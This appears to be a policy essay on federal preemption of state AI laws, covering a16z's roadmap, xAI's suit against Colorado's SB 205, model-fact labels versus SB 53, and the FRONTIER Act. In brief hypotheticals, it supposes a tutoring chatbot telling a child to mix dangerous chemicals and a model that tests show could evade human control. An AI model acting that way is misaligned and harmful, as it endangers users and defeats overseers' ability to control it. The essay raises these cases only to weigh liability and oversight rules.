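Seven months later, Ramaswamy and Perault conceded in "The Evidence Gap" that judges "almost never have the data" for Pike balancing and that the doctrine does not specify how far costs must exceed benefits. A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, but the cases do not settle whether one that costs $3 or $4 would.

Under their proposed remedies, legislators would accompany a bill with a statement estimating its compliance costs, describing the harm it targets and how often that harm occurs, and explaining why they rejected less burdensome options. After enactment, a government office would check every six to twelve months whether the forecasts had come true. OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, would publish cost-benefit studies of state laws that the attorney general or the commerce secretary had flagged as possibly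 excessive. Companies could report their costs anonymously to the Commerce Department.

Governments that are not parties to a case would then submit the evidence to judges in filings called statements of interest. The federal government would submit its studies, the state that passed the law would document its benefits, and other states could describe the costs to their own residents.

Several of these proposals are sensible whatever one thinks of a16z, and the paper acknowledges that better evidence could save some state laws in court. But few of the people who would supply that evidence are neutral. OIRA answers to a president who has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and it would study the laws his appointees had selected. A company that reports anonymously can exaggerate its costs without facing cross-examination, and state legislators have an incentive to exaggerate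 the benefits. Reviews by outside researchers after enactment would be the most credible part of the scheme, but they would come too late for a company that challenges a law before it takes effect.

More data would only partly help courts compare a law's costs and benefits. Gorsuch thought no legal rule could guide a court in weighing producers' costs against voters' moral and health concerns. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and Roberts both replied that courts regularly weigh unlike things, and OIRA's long practice of valuing health and safety supports their view.

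The harder problem with AI is that legislators can estimate how often AI-assisted fraud occurs, but not how likely an AI-assisted biological attack is, because one has never happened. The proposed statements would therefore work better for laws on the use of AI than for safety laws on its development, the laws Ramaswamy most wants courts to examine. Until the evidence improves, this uncertainty favors the states, because a challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive.

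### The executive order and xAI's lawsuit

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he regards as excessive state regulation of AI. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of 50 discordant ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It directs the Commerce Department to identify onerous state laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, partly on Commerce Clause grounds.

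The Harvard Law Review essay objects that differences between state laws are not in themselves a constitutional injury, and that the Justice Department cannot use litigation to create a national standard that Congress has not passed. The task force can still bring individual cases, but it must prove the burden of each law separately.

Colorado's SB 205 was the only state law the order named. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it before it took effect on 30 June. HR Dive lists claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department relied on equal protection. It argued that the law would make developers discriminate to avoid unequal outcomes, and that the law permits discrimination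 that promotes diversity. The administration's first lawsuit against a state AI law therefore did not depend on the doctrine Ramaswamy emphasizes.

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend deadlines in the case because legislators might change the law. A magistrate judge then shielded companies from penalties for violations up to 14 days after any ruling on a preliminary injunction.

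By 9 May both chambers of the legislature had passed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to AlgeriaTech, it would repeal SB 205 and cover a narrower category of automated decision-making technology. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that the bill also drops mandatory bias audits and moves the start date to January 2027. The bill went to Governor Jared Polis, who had campaigned for major changes to SB 205.

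When the legislature voted, no court had ruled on xAI's dormant Commerce Clause claim. The pause was based on the parties' agreement, and the judge did not decide whether SB 205 was constitutional. Repeal would also remove the law xAI had challenged, so the company would have to amend its complaint or challenge the replacement. Other states kept legislating. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists Illinois, California and New York among the states with laws on the most powerful models.

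## What the federal standard should contain

A court can strike down a state AI law, but only Congress can put a national one in its place. a16z's roadmap of December 2025 asks Congress to do nine things:

1. punish people who use AI to cause harm
2. protect children
3. guard against catastrophic cyber and national security risks
4. set one standard for what developers disclose about their models
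5. take the lead on AI development while states police harmful use
6. train workers and students
7. invest in computing power, data and energy
8. fund AI research
9. use AI to improve government services.

The last four proposals mostly involve spending. Congress would pay for retraining, apprenticeships and AI lessons in schools. A new National AI Competitiveness Institute would give startups, researchers and agencies access to computing power and data. Scientists with federal grants would share their non-sensitive data where possible, and agencies would plan their own use of AI and open their purchasing to small companies. The institute would help a16z's portfolio companies, but also university researchers.

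### Existing law, children and national security

Under the first proposal, Congress would state that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust laws apply when somebody breaks them with AI. Defendants would keep their usual defenses. In negligence cases, judges would consider whether a company had adopted safeguards in good faith, in line with best practice for its industry and size.

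Suppose a tutoring chatbot from a ten-person startup tells a child to mix two dangerous chemicals. Testing the chatbot would count in the startup's favor but would not by itself protect it from liability. Courts already ask whether a defendant took reasonable care, so most of this restates existing law. The startup would benefit mainly from the reference to company size. That is hard to defend to the child's parents, because the injury is the same whatever the size of the company.

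Children under 13 could not use AI services without a parent's consent. For users aged 13 to 17, parents could control privacy and content settings, limit hours of use and see basic information about how their child uses the tool. Providers would have to tell these users that they are talking to an AI, that it is not a licensed professional, and that it cannot replace mental health care or help in a crisis. But the extra protections for teenagers would apply only when a provider knows that a user is a minor, and the roadmap proposes no age checks, so a company could avoid some of these duties by not finding out users' ages.

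The firm opposes banning minors from using AI altogether. In *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, an April 2026 conversation, McCune and Perault discuss bills that would impose such a ban. Perault argues that a ban makes sense only when the great majority of a technology's uses are harmful, and McCune complains that legislators hide broad bans inside bills about children. Ramaswamy does not take part in the conversation, but Perault credits him, among others, with the firm's principle of regulating AI's use rather than its development.

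On national security, besides the federal testing office, the roadmap would relax antitrust rules so that AI companies could warn one another about misuse. It would also loosen rules that a16z says slow banks' use of AI in their defenses. These ideas are reasonable, but the argument for them is weaker. a16z claims that AI adds no net cyber risk because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike, but a hospital that cannot afford the new defenses still faces the new attacks.

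The White House soon expressed more concern about these risks than the roadmap had. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes how officials who had dismissed such risks changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. An executive order called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate models before release. Then, on 12 June, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise this restriction from powers that Congress never designed for AI, though he takes no side on whether it was wise.

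### Model facts and safety reports

The transparency proposal is the most specific in the roadmap. It compares "AI model facts" to the nutrition label on food. Developers of base models, on which other companies build products, would answer five short sets of questions. Less powerful models would be exempt, and no developer would have to reveal trade secrets or model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The label for an imaginary model called Heron 2 might look like this:

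| Model fact | Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Who built it? | Larkspur Labs, Denver |
| When did it come out, and what period does its training data cover? | 3 March 2027; data up to September 2026 |
| What is it for, and what can it take in and produce? | Writing, research and coding; text and images in, text out |
| Which languages does it support? | English, French and Spanish |
| What are the terms of use? | Free for personal use; businesses need a paid license |

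A parent looking for help with Portuguese homework can see from the label that Heron 2 doesn't support the language, and a nurse can see that it may have no information about a drug that reached the market in November. The label would cost Larkspur almost nothing, but neither of them could learn from it how often Heron 2 invents facts. A safety regulator would learn even less, because the entries would be the same whether or not Heron 2 could help somebody build a biological weapon.

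California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is much more useful to the regulator. As Bullock explains, laws of this kind make frontier companies publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a model card for each new model covering its capabilities, limits and safety test results. Companies must also report critical incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. The regulator could therefore read how Larkspur tests for biological risks and how Heron 2 performed. SB 53 also requires several of the facts on a16z's label, including the release date, languages and intended uses, so consumers would lose little under California's approach.

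These documents can lack substance. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose cursory framework is enough to comply, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. McCune similarly complains that safety reports sound good but may not keep anybody safe. McCune adds that they favor the companies with the most lawyers, though few small companies train models that SB 53 covers. The point about safety is fair, but it is also a reason for a federal agency to set minimum standards for the reports, which the roadmap doesn't propose.

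a16z has a constitutional reason for preferring its label. The roadmap warns that courts may reject mandatory disclosures that are controversial, not factual or unduly burdensome. A release date is a plain fact, whereas a company's view of whether its model could cause a catastrophe is partly a judgment. That may make the label easier to defend in court, but it also keeps out most of what a regulator needs to know.

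### What the roadmap leaves open

If the federal office found that Heron 2 could evade human control, Larkspur could still release it the next day, because nothing in the roadmap obliges a developer to act on a test result. McCune and Perault's conversation suggests that this is deliberate. Perault considers it licensing to require a set score on a government benchmark before release, and he fears that a few large companies would shape the benchmark to suit themselves. He would prefer a range of affordable benchmarks and would let consumers and government buyers judge the results. That might work well for people choosing between products, but it doesn't protect the victims of a cyberattack, who didn't choose the model that the attacker used.

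The roadmap also doesn't name any state law that would be displaced or use the word "preemption". It proposes that Congress establish its "leadership" in regulating development, with safe harbors that confirm the states' power to regulate use and hear tort claims. Because courts presume that states may legislate, a statute with this wording might not displace any state law.

The roadmap also does not provide a way to settle disputes over the line. Chatbot safeguards for minors, for example, could fall on either side of it. If Congress neither defined the terms nor assigned an agency to apply them, judges would have to do so one lawsuit at a time.

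### Putting the line into a statute

Later federal proposals had to be more precise:

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | AI laws that impose undue burdens | Traditional police powers, zoning |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Generally applicable laws, rules on what happens after deployment |
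| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | Generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, state purchasing |
| FRONTIER Act, revised summary of November 2026 | Laws less protective than the bill | Laws more protective than the bill |

The White House published its recommendations on 20 March and repeated the executive order's call for a "minimally burdensome" standard, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Perault liked them because he read them as focusing preemption on development and leaving the states their police powers. But a test of undue burden depends on a law's cost, whereas Ramaswamy divides federal from state authority by a law's subject. The White House's wording could therefore allow a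 state rule about training that costs little to follow, but might preempt an expensive one about hiring software.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an exchange in which states would stop regulating AI development for three years, and large frontier developers would publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year by federally licensed organizations. The developers' duties would also expire after three years.

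The draft's preemption clause came close to the division Ramaswamy had asked for, but its safety duties did not. In April, Perault had dismissed audits as paperwork that burdens startups without much benefit and said the firm would strongly oppose safety frameworks like SB 53's. a16z does not appear to have responded publicly to the draft or to the bill that followed it. NetChoice, a technology trade group, welcomed the draft's federal standard the day the draft came out.

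### The objections and the rewrite

The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. The draft contained the kind of curb on state AI laws that state lawmakers had opposed in their December 2025 letter. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

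Haworth also said the states would get nothing in return, which is unfair to the draft. Bullock considered its safety rules the best yet proposed at the federal level, largely because the Commerce Department could write detailed regulations and enforce minimum standards. Illinois also requires audits, but the AI companies choose and pay the auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write further rules for them. Bullock expects those auditors to compete by being lenient. He still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because the preemption was too broad.

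His argument starts with the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption statute uses. Courts have usually judged a state law by its effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on meat sales because it effectively commanded slaughterhouses, which federal law already regulated. By the same reasoning, a state rule for deployers would count as regulating development if companies could realistically comply only by retraining a model.

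On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of Texas's AI law, California's AB 2013 and Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, which Governor Polis had signed on 14 May. It might also have displaced child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's, but DLA Piper thought laws on companion chatbots would survive. If specialists disagree this much about which laws the draft would displace, a startup can hardly know which ones it may ignore, yet giving startups certainty is one of a16z's main reasons for wanting preemption.

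Bullock worried even more about blocking future state laws. States could not have responded to new risks from AI development from 2027 to 2029, and Congress might not have updated its own rules. He also thought it was poor politics to ask supporters of child safety laws to give them up for a bill with no protections for children.

Supporters replied that risks from AI cross state lines, so people's protection should not depend on where they live. Some commentators thought the clause would displace only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock said this would be a very reasonable trade and that the sponsors should amend the bill to make that limit clear.

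Industry groups also make an economic argument for preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated in November 2025 that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association calculated from its own assumptions. The total is therefore mostly a growth forecast and doesn't measure what companies spend to comply with fifty sets of rules.

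The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, and gave Bullock much of what he wanted. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's preemption clause as aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Trahan's office that does not quote a16z. Another supporter, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, still wanted a guarantee that state laws would stay in force until the federal rules replacing them were ready.

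The FRONTIER Act also specifies what would happen after a dangerous test result, which the roadmap leaves open. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to retain an independent organization to assess their safety measures continuously. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. An order based on a preliminary finding would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order.

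Developers need no permission to release a model, and the government has to justify stopping them, so this is not licensing in Perault's sense. It would also burden few startups. Even the middle tier, whose members must publish a framework and pay for an annual audit, starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, which a well-funded young lab could reach but a typical small company could not.

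### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. Democrats then won the midterm elections and will control both chambers from January (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Any bill the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

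On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

A federal floor would remove much of what a16z hopes to gain from preemption. Larkspur would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter ones in California or New York, so it could face more regulation than before without getting a single standard. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are stricter. A state might require fewer reports than Congress but set earlier deadlines, and it isn't obvious which protects people better. But the states would keep the power to respond to new risks, which was Bullock's main concern about the June draft.

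A floor would also have to win over President Trump, whose March recommendations favored light rules and preemption of burdensome state laws. McCune considers White House support essential for any AI bill. Meanwhile, the administration has looked for ways to act without Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

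In April, McCune said he would not be surprised if Congress acted by the end of 2026 or took another two years. The leading bill was still being revised in late November, so the longer wait looks more likely.
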